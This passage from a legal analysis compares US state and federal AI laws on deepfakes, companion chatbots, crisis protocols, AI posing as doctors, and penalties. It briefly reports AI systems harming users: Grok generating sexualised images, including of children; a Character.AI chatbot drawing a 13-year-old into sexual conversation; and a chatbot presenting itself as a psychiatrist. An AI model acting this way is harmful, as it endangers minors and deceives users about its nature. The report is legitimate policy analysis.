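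SB 441 also covers nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. The owner of a publicly accessible nudification app is liable to the victim if the owner knew, or recklessly ignored, that the victim had not consented. Under the same condition, websites that recklessly help people make or share the images for payment are liable, as are companies that recklessly process the payments. Payment companies are an obvious target because the tools often have paid features. The National Association of Attorneys General describes a lawsuit by a 16-year-old girl against the company behind one such app, ClothOff, which allegedly charged extra for a menu of pornographic poses.

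An app meets the definition in SB 441 only if its owner "primarily designed and marketed" it for making intimate deepfakes. That would probably exclude Grok, the general-purpose chatbot on the social network X. Over eleven days in December 2025 and January 2026, users prompted Grok to produce an estimated three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children, according to the association. Thirty-five attorneys general then urged Grok's developer, xAI, to adopt safeguards.

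Developers of general-purpose AI could be prosecuted in Texas, because the criminal offence covers anyone who knowingly produces an intimate deepfake. SB 441 gives them an affirmative defence, which they must prove. The developer must have banned such images in terms that users accept before they get access, and must have taken technical steps to prevent them. The law's examples include filtering the output and training data, and giving people a way to report abuse.

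Under Arkansas's HB 1529, the attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator if the deepfake came substantially or entirely from a prompt-based tool and the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Victims can also sue the developer, and the clause on their suits doesn't repeat the condition about safeguards. Read literally, that clause would make even a developer with reasonable safeguards liable to a victim, though a court might well reject that reading. The Yomiuri's reference to penalties for developers has some basis in Arkansas, though the developer's liability is civil.

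Before the 2026 sessions, MultiState expected new bills on sexual deepfakes to reach beyond individual creators. The Utah Legislature's *Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act* does so by covering platforms and "generation services", which make images. Neither may distribute a counterfeit intimate image without first obtaining and verifying the consent of the person shown. The person must give that consent expressly, freely and with full knowledge of what the image is for.

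According to a summary from the Utah Legislature, victims can recover damages, including punitive damages, and companies with reasonable safeguards have some protection from liability. The act's requirements take effect on 1 January 2027. Utah will require websites to check for consent before an image goes out, while Texas lets them wait for a complaint. If Utah's rule works as written, it should stop many more images, but checking consent is much more work for a platform than answering requests.

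### The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025, when most states already had laws on sexual deepfakes. It created seven federal crimes, which cover publishing real intimate images without consent, publishing "digital forgeries", and threatening to do either. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered with AI or other technology, of an identifiable person. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended harm or that the publication caused it, according to the North Dakota Legislature. The rules are stricter when the victim is a child.

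The act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements. Critics call the act too broad and fear censorship, according to Built In's *12 Tech Laws That Take Effect in 2026* (2026).

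Anyone who posts an intimate deepfake of a neighbour in Texas can therefore break both state and federal law. For large social networks, the federal deadline of 48 hours makes the state's 72-hour deadline largely redundant. The Texas rule still matters for other sites because it covers any website or app on which the material appears, while the federal duty covers only services that mainly host what users post or that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Texas also lets victims themselves sue the owner of the website or app.

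The federal act left much to the states. *AI is being used to abuse children* (Challis, 2026) points out that the act covers publishing intimate images but not creating or storing them. Someone who makes an intimate deepfake of an adult without sharing it or threatening to share it commits no crime under the act, but does under Arkansas's HB 1529. The federal removal duty also does little about the tools used to make deepfakes, because it applies only after someone has published an image.

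Images of invented children also fall outside the act, which protects only real people. Older federal laws on obscenity and child pornography cover some of these images, though a federal court has limited their use against private possession at home. The act does not cover non-sexual election deepfakes or the commercial use of a person's voice. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide for campaigns, confirms that no federal law yet regulates AI imitations in political advertising.

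### Election deepfakes

The Yomiuri's election example, the Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025), is weaker in some ways than the 60-day ban the newspaper described, and it starts earlier.

Under the statute, the rule applies "within 60 days of the initiation of voting", and voting can start well before election day. If voting began 30 days before the election, the rule would start 90 days before it. The rule presumably also covers the weeks after voting opens, since otherwise it would end just as people began to vote.

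The ban applies only to unlabelled deepfakes. An advertiser can legally use a deepfake by adding a statement that AI has significantly edited it and that it shows speech or conduct that only appears authentic. The act requires the label to be in bold 12-point type in print, to fill at least 4% of the picture's height on television, and to last at least eight seconds in audio.

The ban also covers few people. An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature applied to any person or group that distributed, published or displayed an election deepfake. Lawmakers then narrowed it, as a later mark-up shows, and the final act covers only those "working in an official election capacity" who "pay for or sponsor" the deepfake. The act doesn't define "official election capacity". A candidate's campaign surely qualifies, but it is unclear whether a wealthy supporter acting alone would. An ordinary voter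 who makes a deepfake at home and posts it for free is almost certainly outside the law.

Alabama's law, Alabama Legislature's *HB172* (2024), has applied since October 2024 and is built differently.

| | Montana SB 25 | Alabama HB 172 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can break it | those working in an official election capacity | any person |
| What they must do | pay for or sponsor a deepfake | distribute one, or agree with someone to distribute it |
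| When | within 60 days of the start of voting | within 90 days before an election |
| Whom it must show | a candidate or party on the ballot | any individual |
| What they must know | knew, or should have known, that it was a deepfake | knew that it was false |
| What they must intend | to injure a reputation or deceive a voter | to harm a candidate and to change votes by deceiving voters |
| Likely effect | not an element | both results must be reasonably likely |
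| Label | makes it legal | makes it legal |
| Satire and parody | exempt | exempt only if it depends on human impersonation and not on technology |

Alabama's law covers more people than Montana's, but violations are harder to prove. A prosecutor in Alabama must prove two separate intentions and show that the deepfake was likely to achieve both. In Montana, a careless sponsor can be liable, because it is enough that the sponsor should have known. To stop a deepfake in court, a Montana candidate must prove the violation by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil cases usually require. An Alabama plaintiff must prove the defendant's knowledge to the same standard.

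The two periods are closer than they look. For the election of 3 November 2026, Alabama's period began on 5 August, and Montana's would have begun the same day if voting had opened 30 days before the election.

Alabama's exception for satire seems to leave out parody made with AI, since it protects only a performer's own impersonation. Kohls, who makes AI parody videos, asked the state whether such videos were illegal. In its reply, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2024) called the law an "extremely narrow prohibition" and listed everything a prosecutor would have to prove. According to Alabama Political Reporter's *AG* (2024), parody falls outside the law because the law applies only if a reasonable viewer would wrongly believe that the person really said or did what the video shows. On this reading, the law is much less harsh than the exception alone suggests. The reading is sensible,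 but it protects only obvious parody, and the office's letter doesn't bind a court.

Both states make exceptions for broadcasters and websites. News programmes may show a deepfake if they make clear that its authenticity is in doubt. Montana also exempts broadcasters that air a deepfake as a paid advertisement, leaving the sponsor responsible.

When the Yomiuri published its survey, 28 states had passed laws on election deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*. Ryan counted 33 as of 30 July 2026. The five additions are probably Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont, which the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen lists in its *Tracker* as having enacted laws in 2026. Two of the 33 laws are no longer in effect, because Massachusetts's expired in February 2025 and a court struck down Hawaii's.

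That leaves 31, which matches the NCSL's June count, reported in Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) gives 29. The Massachusetts House passed two bills in February, but the state Senate had not acted on them by late August.

Montana and Alabama, like most states with deepfake laws, allow deepfakes that are labelled. Of the 31 states the NCSL lists, 28 require disclosure, and only Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban some election deepfakes even with a label. Ryan counts four states without an exception for labels, probably because that list includes California, whose law a federal judge struck down in 2025. Minnesota bans unauthorised deepfakes that someone circulates with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, according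 to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

In July 2025, 18 of the 28 states with election deepfake laws applied them only for a set number of days around an election, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation* (2025). The limit is usually 60 to 120 days. Labelling laws are the easier choice for legislators worried about free speech, but they depend on advertisers to disclose their use of AI, and Japan Today's *AI ads are popular in 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that many were not doing so.

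Arkansas, which the survey uses as its example of a state with a law on sexual deepfakes, has no law on election deepfakes. Two such bills failed there in May 2025, according to Public Citizen.

### Voices and likenesses for sale or fraud

Many states have long recognised a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice or image. Arkansas put one into statute in 2016. The Arkansas General Assembly's *To Amend the Frank Broyles Publicity Rights Protection Act of 2016* (2025) changed the definition of "likeness" to include AI-generated likenesses, and protects people whose photograph or voice AI has reproduced. Because the right centres on commercial use, an AI copy of a singer's voice in an advertisement could break the law even if it harmed nobody's reputation.

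This was one of at least four deepfake laws that Arkansas passed in 2025. MultiState's *AI Policy Overview Arkansas* lists it with HB 1529, HB 1877 and HB 1967. HB 1967 bans distributing an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent.

Montana treats a person's voice and likeness as property. WashU Law lists the state's law on the "Property Right in Use of Names, Voices, and Visual Likenesses" with the date 1 August 2025. MultiState found new laws that year on digital replicas, or AI copies of real people, in Arkansas, Montana, Pennsylvania and Utah. At least four states therefore have such laws, and the total is probably a good deal higher, because some states acted earlier and an older right of publicity may cover AI copies without amendment.

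The categories also overlap. Public Citizen lists Pennsylvania's SB 649, which became law in July 2025, as an election deepfake law, and MultiState probably also counts it as the state's rule on digital replicas.

A New York law on advertising looks similar, but its purpose is to let viewers know what they are watching. Since June 2026, advertisers there have had to label "synthetic performers", AI-generated people who appear in place of actors, according to Associated Press' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). The performer need not resemble a real person, so the law does not depend on anyone's consent.

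Fraud is the use of deepfakes that least requires a new law, because ordinary fraud laws already apply. If a criminal copies a woman's voice and phones her father to ask for money, the prosecutor has to prove that the caller lied to get the money, whether the caller used AI or mimicked her voice unaided.

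## What the laws say about chatbots, suicide and medical advice

Unlike most deepfake laws, chatbot laws put duties on the operator, the company that makes a chatbot available to users. Some of these laws deal with users who mention suicide, and others bar chatbots from presenting themselves as doctors or therapists.

### Two approaches to suicide

When the Yomiuri published its survey, laws in New Hampshire and Texas banned using AI to encourage suicide, and laws in California and New York required operators to have a crisis protocol.

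New Hampshire's HB 143 took effect on 1 January 2026 and widened the crime of endangering a child. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Endangering Welfare of Child or Incompetent*, the provider of an AI chat program commits the crime by directing a message to a child while knowing that the message is intended to encourage, recommend or facilitate certain conduct "imminently". That conduct includes suicide, self-harm, illegal use of drugs or alcohol, violent crime and sexually explicit conduct.

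Texas's HB 149 protects adults as well as children. MultiState summarises it as a ban on using AI to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. A ban on *using* AI this way seems aimed at deliberate acts by a person or company, not at unplanned replies by the software.

Suppose a 15-year-old has been talking to a companion chatbot for an hour and writes that life no longer seems worth living. The operator knows the user's age.

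New Hampshire doesn't require the operator to do anything, so the chatbot can ignore the remark or change the subject. Even if it replied with encouragement, a prosecutor would have to prove that the operator knew the reply was meant to encourage the user. That would be very hard, because nobody at the company writes the replies or reads them before the user does. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a Virginia state commission on technology, explains that even developers don't know in advance how a chatbot will answer. The Texas ban doesn't require a response to the teenager either.

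The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must provide a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator doesn't have to end the conversation, tell a parent or bring in a human.

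*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires a similar referral and is more explicit about detection. The protocol must include "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal remarks. An operator may therefore have broken the law if its software misses a plain statement, but probably not if it misses a vague hint. California requires operators to maintain a protocol, and it is unclear whether an operator with a good one breaks the law if its chatbot fails to follow it in a single conversation.

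| | New Hampshire | Texas | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule protects | children | all users | all users | all users |
| Duty before any conversation | none | none | have a protocol and publish details | have a protocol |
| Duty when a user mentions suicide | none | none | refer the user to a crisis service | detect the remark and refer the user |
| Must the operator know or intend the harm? | yes | probably | no | no |

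New Hampshire's ban would apply to someone who deliberately built a chatbot to harm children, which is not what parents or legislators usually worry about. The crisis protocol laws apply to far more conversations, although an operator can meet much of the requirement with an automatic message.

### SB 243 clause by clause

California's law has become the main model for other states, so its details matter beyond California.

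| Subject | What the operator must do | For which users |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | give a clear notice that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | all |
| Suicide | maintain a crisis protocol and publish details online | all |
| Suitability | warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | all |
| Disclosure to minors | tell the user that they are interacting with AI | known minors |
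| Breaks | at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | known minors |
| Sexual content | take reasonable measures to prevent sexual images and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct | known minors |
| Reporting | report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from 1 July 2027 | not applicable |

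The three duties towards minors apply only if the operator "knows" that the user is a minor. The act doesn't require operators to check anyone's age, so a 13-year-old who enters a false date of birth gets the adult version.

The break reminder applies to continuing conversations, so a child who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night would never see one. *N.Y. General Business § 1702* doesn't require a break reminder, but it does require operators to tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Operators need to give the opening notice only once a day.

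SB 243's clause on sexual content covers images and statements telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, but it may not cover sexual role-play in text. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes chat logs on the phone of Juliana Montoya, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in 2023. Character.AI chatbots had drawn her into sexual conversations that she had not started. Much of a conversation like that could be legal under SB 243.

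The annual reports must state how many crisis notices the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols, without any personal information. The office will publish the data. An operator with good detection software will report more notices than one whose software misses most suicidal remarks, so the figures will need careful reading.

SB 243 exempts three kinds of product:

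- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance;
- video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that do not sustain a relationship with the user or tend to provoke emotional responses.

According to JCOTS, legislators added the exemptions for games and speakers at the request of industry representatives, and many advocacy groups then withdrew their support. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news site, reported that CCIA, the technology trade association, came to support the bill. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight, two child-safety groups, backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, instead. The exemptions are fairly narrow. For example, they don't cover a game character that will talk about self-harm.

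### Which chatbots the laws cover

Half of American adults use chatbots, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support, according to a Pew survey cited by JCOTS. Many of those people probably use general assistants such as ChatGPT, so it matters whether a law on "companion" chatbots covers these assistants too.

California's definition covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's "social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. ChatGPT can arguably do all of this. The exemption for productivity tools probably wouldn't exempt ChatGPT, because it applies only to bots with no other use.

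New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. All three features are required, so a chatbot that never asks an unprompted question about feelings is outside the definition. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, and a company could describe most general assistants that way.

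New Hampshire's law refers to applications whose "sole purpose" is open-ended AI conversation. The sentence is badly written, so the phrase could apply to every service in a long list or only to the last one. If it applies to all of them, the law might not cover an assistant that also searches the web or makes pictures. The law also exempts chat characters that are "integral or incidental" to a video game, film or streaming service, even if they will talk about any subject.

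Later laws also vary in which chatbots they cover. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that Washington's definition is similar to California's. Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) found broader wording in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, whose laws cover any bot that simulates human conversation.

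| Law | General assistant such as ChatGPT | Game character that will discuss anything |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | probably covered | probably covered |
| New York, 2025 law | probably not | only with all three features |
| New Hampshire HB 143 | unclear | exempt |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | covered unless an exemption applies | covered unless an exemption applies |

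These entries are interpretations of the definitions, and no court has confirmed them. JCOTS argues that lawmakers shouldn't distinguish companion chatbots from other chatbots, because the same technology and design features cause the harm in both. That is a good argument for broad definitions, though a broad law also covers homework helpers and other tools that few people would consider companions.

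### Why the survey found six states

The Future of Privacy Forum and MultiState listed the same five states with new chatbot laws in 2025, although MultiState filed two of them under developers and three under deployers. The Transparency Coalition listed four of the five, omitting New Hampshire.

The Transparency Coalition was describing laws that require safety protocols and disclosure notices. New Hampshire's law requires neither, which is probably why the Coalition left it out. The regulatory news service MLex mistakenly included New Hampshire's law when it described all five laws on the Forum's list as requiring notices or protocols.

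kimjc00 does not name the Yomiuri's six states. The sixth is most likely Texas, because HB 149 deals with the encouragement of self-harm and the newspaper linked chatbot laws to suicide. The Future of Privacy Forum lists HB 149 under government use and liability, so someone counting only its chatbot laws would miss it. Illinois and Nevada, which restrict AI therapy, are also possible, but the newspaper probably counted them among the ten states that stop AI from posing as a doctor.

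Only two of the five laws on the Forum's list require a crisis protocol. Maine's LD 1727 requires a business to disclose that a chatbot is not human if customers could be misled. Utah's HB 452 covers mental health chatbots and restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. A reader who saw "six states" beside California's suicide rule could easily have thought all six had a similar rule.

### Twelve, fourteen or sixteen laws in 2026

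Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, according to *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Pluribus News counted four new laws by April in *Lawmakers weigh how best to safeguard kids on chatbots* and six by May in *Teen harms fuel wave of laws targeting AI companions*. Later counts seem to conflict.

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
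| MultiState | June | 12 states | companion chatbot laws, described as new in 2026 |
| NYU | 1 July | 14 laws | new laws on companion chatbots |
| JCOTS | end of July | 16 laws | all new chatbot laws |
| Tobey and colleagues | 1 September | 12 states | companion chatbot laws from any year |

The two figures of 12 are different counts. MultiState named 11 states and listed Hawaii separately, as waiting for the governor's signature. Those 11 include California and New York, whose companion laws date from 2025, so only nine had passed their first such law in 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, named the same 11 states in June and did not describe them all as new. Hawaii's bill then became law, bringing the total to the 12 states that Tobey and colleagues list, ten of which have laws from 2026.

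NYU and JCOTS counted laws, and they seem to have included more kinds. Tobey and colleagues separately list eight laws on mental health chatbots. Three are the 2025 laws of Illinois, Nevada and Utah, and five are later laws from Delaware, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Adding those five to the ten new companion laws gives 15, which is between NYU's 14 and JCOTS's 16. JCOTS thanks NYU's Brennen for providing information, so its total may be NYU's count updated a month later. JCOTS sometimes refers to 16 *states*, but this is probably a mistake, since Rhode Island passed two of the laws.

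If the Yomiuri's six were the Forum's five and Texas, the same count in September would have found about 19 states.

Most of the newer companion laws require more of operators than SB 243 does. MultiState found that Connecticut and Washington require operators to remind minors every hour that they are talking to AI. Georgia and Washington extend the crisis protocol to eating disorders. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to prepare further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, if the 15-year-old kept talking about suicide after seeing the hotline number, the operator would have to provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice.

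Tobey and colleagues say that only Hawaii's law comes close to Oregon's in referring to clinical practice, because it requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243 uses the same phrase.

Connecticut bars companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that is foreseeably *capable* of certain harmful interactions, while most states require reasonable measures against particular kinds of output. Connecticut's test is hard to meet because chatbots can produce almost any sentence. As of September 2026, only the companion laws of California, Hawaii and New York were in force. The other nine take effect in 2027.

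### California's audits and New York's ban on unsafe features

Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in 2025 but promised to develop another bill on young people's use of AI, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Child safety advocates and other groups said the normal legislative process would be better, and the two organisations dropped the measure.

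In September 2026 Newsom signed a set of child safety laws. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that chatbot developers must now assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate those risks, and undergo an independent audit of their compliance. The laws also limit chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The outside audit is a substantial change from SB 243, which relies mainly on operators' own accounts of their protocols.

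New York went further into the design of the product. On 28 October Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that prohibits "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of feature. A chatbot may not, among other things:

- suggest that it is human or alive, or that it has human emotions;
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user;
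- offer personal opinions, emotional appeals or flattery;
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions;
- use health or personal information from an earlier session;
- promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse;
- encourage the user to keep secrets or avoid seeking help;
- produce sexually explicit material.

The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, so it applies to ChatGPT even if its maker says it isn't a companion. A customer service bot or research tool is exempt only if it can't talk about anything else.

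Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called it the strongest AI safety bill for children in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of its terms are broad or undefined. Her concern seems reasonable, since a chatbot that tells a pupil "great answer" might be engaging in flattery, and one that says which of two novels is better might be giving a personal opinion.

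Parts of the list also fit poorly with crisis protocols. If a teenager hints at suicide, a careful chatbot might ask how they are feeling, but the law restricts questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response. The chatbot also couldn't use what the teenager said about suicide in an earlier session. S. 9051-B leaves the 2025 crisis protocol law in place, which should protect questions that help detect suicidal thoughts. The attorney general can write detailed rules, and this would be a good subject for them.

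### Age checks and party lines

Tobey and colleagues found that most companion chatbot laws apply stricter rules for minors when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is under 18. Colorado and Georgia also require operators to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable methods. Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that a user could reach sexually explicit features.

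New York's new law reverses the usual approach by barring operators from offering the restricted features until they have used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. A user's statement counts if they say they are under 18, but not if they say they are an adult. Operators must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

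MLex's *Chatbot bills passed by US states diverge along political lines* reported a party split in May 2026, when few of the year's laws had passed. Of the twelve states with companion laws, eight have Democratic governors and four (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) have Republican ones. The final laws don't split strictly by party on age checks. Three states require some form of age check: Colorado and New York, which have Democratic governors, and Georgia, which has a Republican one.

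Safety advocates and the industry disagree more clearly about when companies must treat a user as a child. *Six states, one playbook*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, who called narrow tests of what a company knows a "technical loophole". An Arizona bill, for example, applied its rules for children only to account holders, so a child using a free chatbot without an account would have had no extra protection. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, argued that even Hawaii's test of "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data. JCOTS also worries that age checks could mean collecting more data on children.

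### Google's part in the bills

In March 2026 Transformer identified six bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with much the same structure as Oregon's new law. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have helped companies such as Google and Meta. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue and narrowly defined when the rules for children applied.

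Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when working with lawmakers. Google and the bills' sponsors did not respond to Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's role.

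The shared wording makes a common source likely, but supporting a bill and suggesting edits does not prove that Google wrote it. In September, NPR reported that Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country and that some laws enacted in 2026 will exempt most of the most popular chatbots.

The bills became law in Hawaii and Idaho. Arizona's governor vetoed the one there, and Nebraska's stalled, although the state passed a chatbot law through another bill, LB 525. Hawaii's final act is the only one of the twelve companion laws without exceptions for business or other narrow uses, according to Tobey and colleagues, so Google doesn't seem to have got everything it wanted there.

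Consumer groups write bills too. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* is a model law that treats chatbots as products and holds their makers responsible for the harm the chatbots cause. More than 70 organisations have endorsed it. The federation publishes the bill under its own name, which makes its origin easier for legislators and voters to see.

### AI that poses as a doctor or therapist

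The Yomiuri counted ten states that ban AI from posing as a doctor. The clearest example is California's AB 489. According to MultiState, it bars AI systems from using terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply a health care licence or suggest that a licensed human is giving the advice. The law would probably stop a chatbot from calling itself "Dr Lee, MD", but not from giving the same advice while presenting itself as software.

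Illinois and Nevada restrict AI therapy itself as well as the use of professional titles. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Illinois's HB 1806 bars anyone from offering or advertising AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for supporting work such as preparing records, but they can't let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapy conversations with clients. Religious counselling, peer support and educational material are exempt.

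Nevada's AB 406 prohibits AI providers from supplying systems designed specifically to provide professional mental health care, and from claiming that their systems can provide it. Therapists may use AI only for administrative tasks, and public schools can't use it to do a counsellor's job.

A company with a therapy app faces very different rules from state to state. It can offer the app in Utah if it tells users that the chatbot isn't human and follows the rules on data and advertising, but it can't offer the app in Nevada. Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*, compared six states and found four approaches. According to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025), some apps have blocked users in states with bans, while others are making no changes until the law is clearer.

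The Star also pointed out that many of these laws don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their developers don't market them for therapy. People still use them for that purpose. In an American Psychological Association survey cited by JCOTS, 35% of psychologists said they had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional. A ban on therapy apps could push some users towards general chatbots that aren't designed for therapy.

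The newspaper's figure of ten is probably too high for laws strictly against impersonation. MultiState's list of 2025 laws that impose duties on private companies includes only four that clearly fit: those of California, Illinois and Nevada, and Oregon's HB 2748, which reserves nursing titles for humans. The Transparency Coalition counted eight states that acted that year to ensure patients receive care from human professionals. If the Yomiuri started from those eight, its ten may include laws that stop insurers from letting software overrule a doctor, which don't concern impersonation.

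Older laws could also have raised the number. *Governing AI in Mental Health*, by Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues, found 143 state bills from January 2022 to May 2025 that could affect AI in mental health care. Twenty had become law, in 11 states. Only 28 of the 143 explicitly mentioned mental health uses, so most were not about chatbots posing as therapists.

A state may not need a special law to act against a chatbot that poses as a doctor. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI over a chatbot that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry", after a state investigation into the unlicensed practice of medicine. Newer laws also cover other professions. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law, for example, also restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as dietitians or attorneys.

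## What the laws say about penalties

The Yomiuri reported correctly that at least 13 states set penalties for breaking AI laws, but the full number is much higher. On 13 January 2026, four days before the survey appeared, Orrick's tracker listed the same 48 states as the newspaper, and its penalties column showed criminal penalties in at least 37 of them.

### Which 13 states?

The totals below are counts of the tracker's entries. The last row also draws on the wording of the New Hampshire and Texas statutes.

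| What the count includes | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Criminal penalties of any kind | 37, or 39 with Utah and Vermont |
| Civil penalties of a stated amount, including those in general privacy laws | 23 |
| Civil penalties in laws specifically about AI | 11 with a stated amount, or 13 with Maine and New Hampshire |
| Penalties for developers or deployers | 9 |
| Criminal penalties that developers or deployers could face | at least 4 |

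The first number is high because so many deepfake laws amend criminal codes. For Utah and Vermont, the tracker lists only "existing penalties apply", but their laws widen offences that are almost certainly criminal. Even 39 is probably too low, because Orrick's business tracker leaves out many of the sexual deepfake laws that Ballotpedia counted.

If professional discipline and the penalties in general privacy laws also count, 47 of the 48 states have some kind of sanction. The exception is Kansas, whose only entry is a ban on state agencies using AI systems such as DeepSeek. Kansas probably has a sanction too, since Ballotpedia counts a sexual deepfake law there.

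The third row comes closest to the newspaper's figure. Eleven states had an AI law with a stated civil penalty: California, Colorado, Illinois, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Texas, Utah and Wisconsin. Maine treats a breach of its chatbot law as an unfair trade practice, and New Hampshire lets the attorney general sue under its chatbot law, which brings the total to 13. The match isn't exact because Connecticut could count as a fourteenth. Its general privacy law requires companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models, and sets a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation.

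The third row doesn't fit kimjc00's reference to developers so well, because the penalties in Minnesota, New Mexico, Oregon and Wisconsin apply to people who share intimate deepfakes or publish unlabelled political material. Without those four states, nine are left.

A looser definition of a developer's penalty can raise the count from nine back to 13. Tennessee and Montana let injured people sue those who distribute tools for making unauthorised copies of a voice or likeness. Arkansas's HB 1529 allows suits against the makers of image generators, and Maryland's insurance commissioner enforces rules on insurers' use of AI. But a definition that broad should also include New Jersey's rules on hiring software and South Carolina's on estate agents, which would raise the count to 15.

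Another possible source is the Future of Privacy Forum's chart, which lists laws from 13 states. However, the chart is dated February 2026, and some of the laws in it carry no penalty, including an Arkansas law on who owns AI output.

The Yomiuri Shimbun most likely looked for penalties that businesses could face and left out most of the criminal law on deepfakes. It can't have found 13 states with criminal penalties aimed at developers, because only California, New Hampshire, New York and Texas clearly have laws under which a company could face charges for building or running an AI system. Two of those four count partly because of their laws on price-fixing software.

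### Prison and criminal fines

American criminal codes divide most crimes into misdemeanours, which usually carry no more than a year in jail, and felonies, which can carry much longer sentences. Deepfake laws use both, and penalties vary widely even within one state.

Louisiana has two laws on sexual deepfakes. Under one, someone who shares an AI-made intimate image to harass or coerce faces up to six months in prison, a fine of up to $750, or both. The other covers distributing a sexual deepfake without the consent of the person shown, and making or possessing one that shows a child. Orrick gives the penalty under this second law as 5 to 30 years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. The two laws overlap, so the penalty could depend largely on which charge the prosecutor chooses.

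Montana's penalties for sexual deepfakes rise with each conviction. A first offence can bring a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, and a later one can bring five years and $10,000. If the image shows someone under 18, the maximum sentence is ten years. The state's election deepfake law sets a fine of up to $5,000 for a first violation, adds up to six months in prison for a second, and allows two years for a third.

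New Jersey's law applies to deepfakes made to help commit any other crime, such as fraud or harassment. It allows a criminal fine of up to $30,000 per violation, and victims can also sue for at least $1,000.

The largest criminal fines are in laws on pricing. California prohibits using or distributing shared pricing software as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The fine can reach $6 million, or double the gain or loss from the offence if that is more. New York makes it a felony to knowingly or recklessly help landlords avoid competing on rent, for example by licensing software that coordinates their prices. A company can be fined up to $1 million, and an individual can go to prison for up to four years.

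### Civil penalties

Most laws that put duties on AI companies rely on civil penalties.

| Law | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion chatbot law | $15,000 per day |
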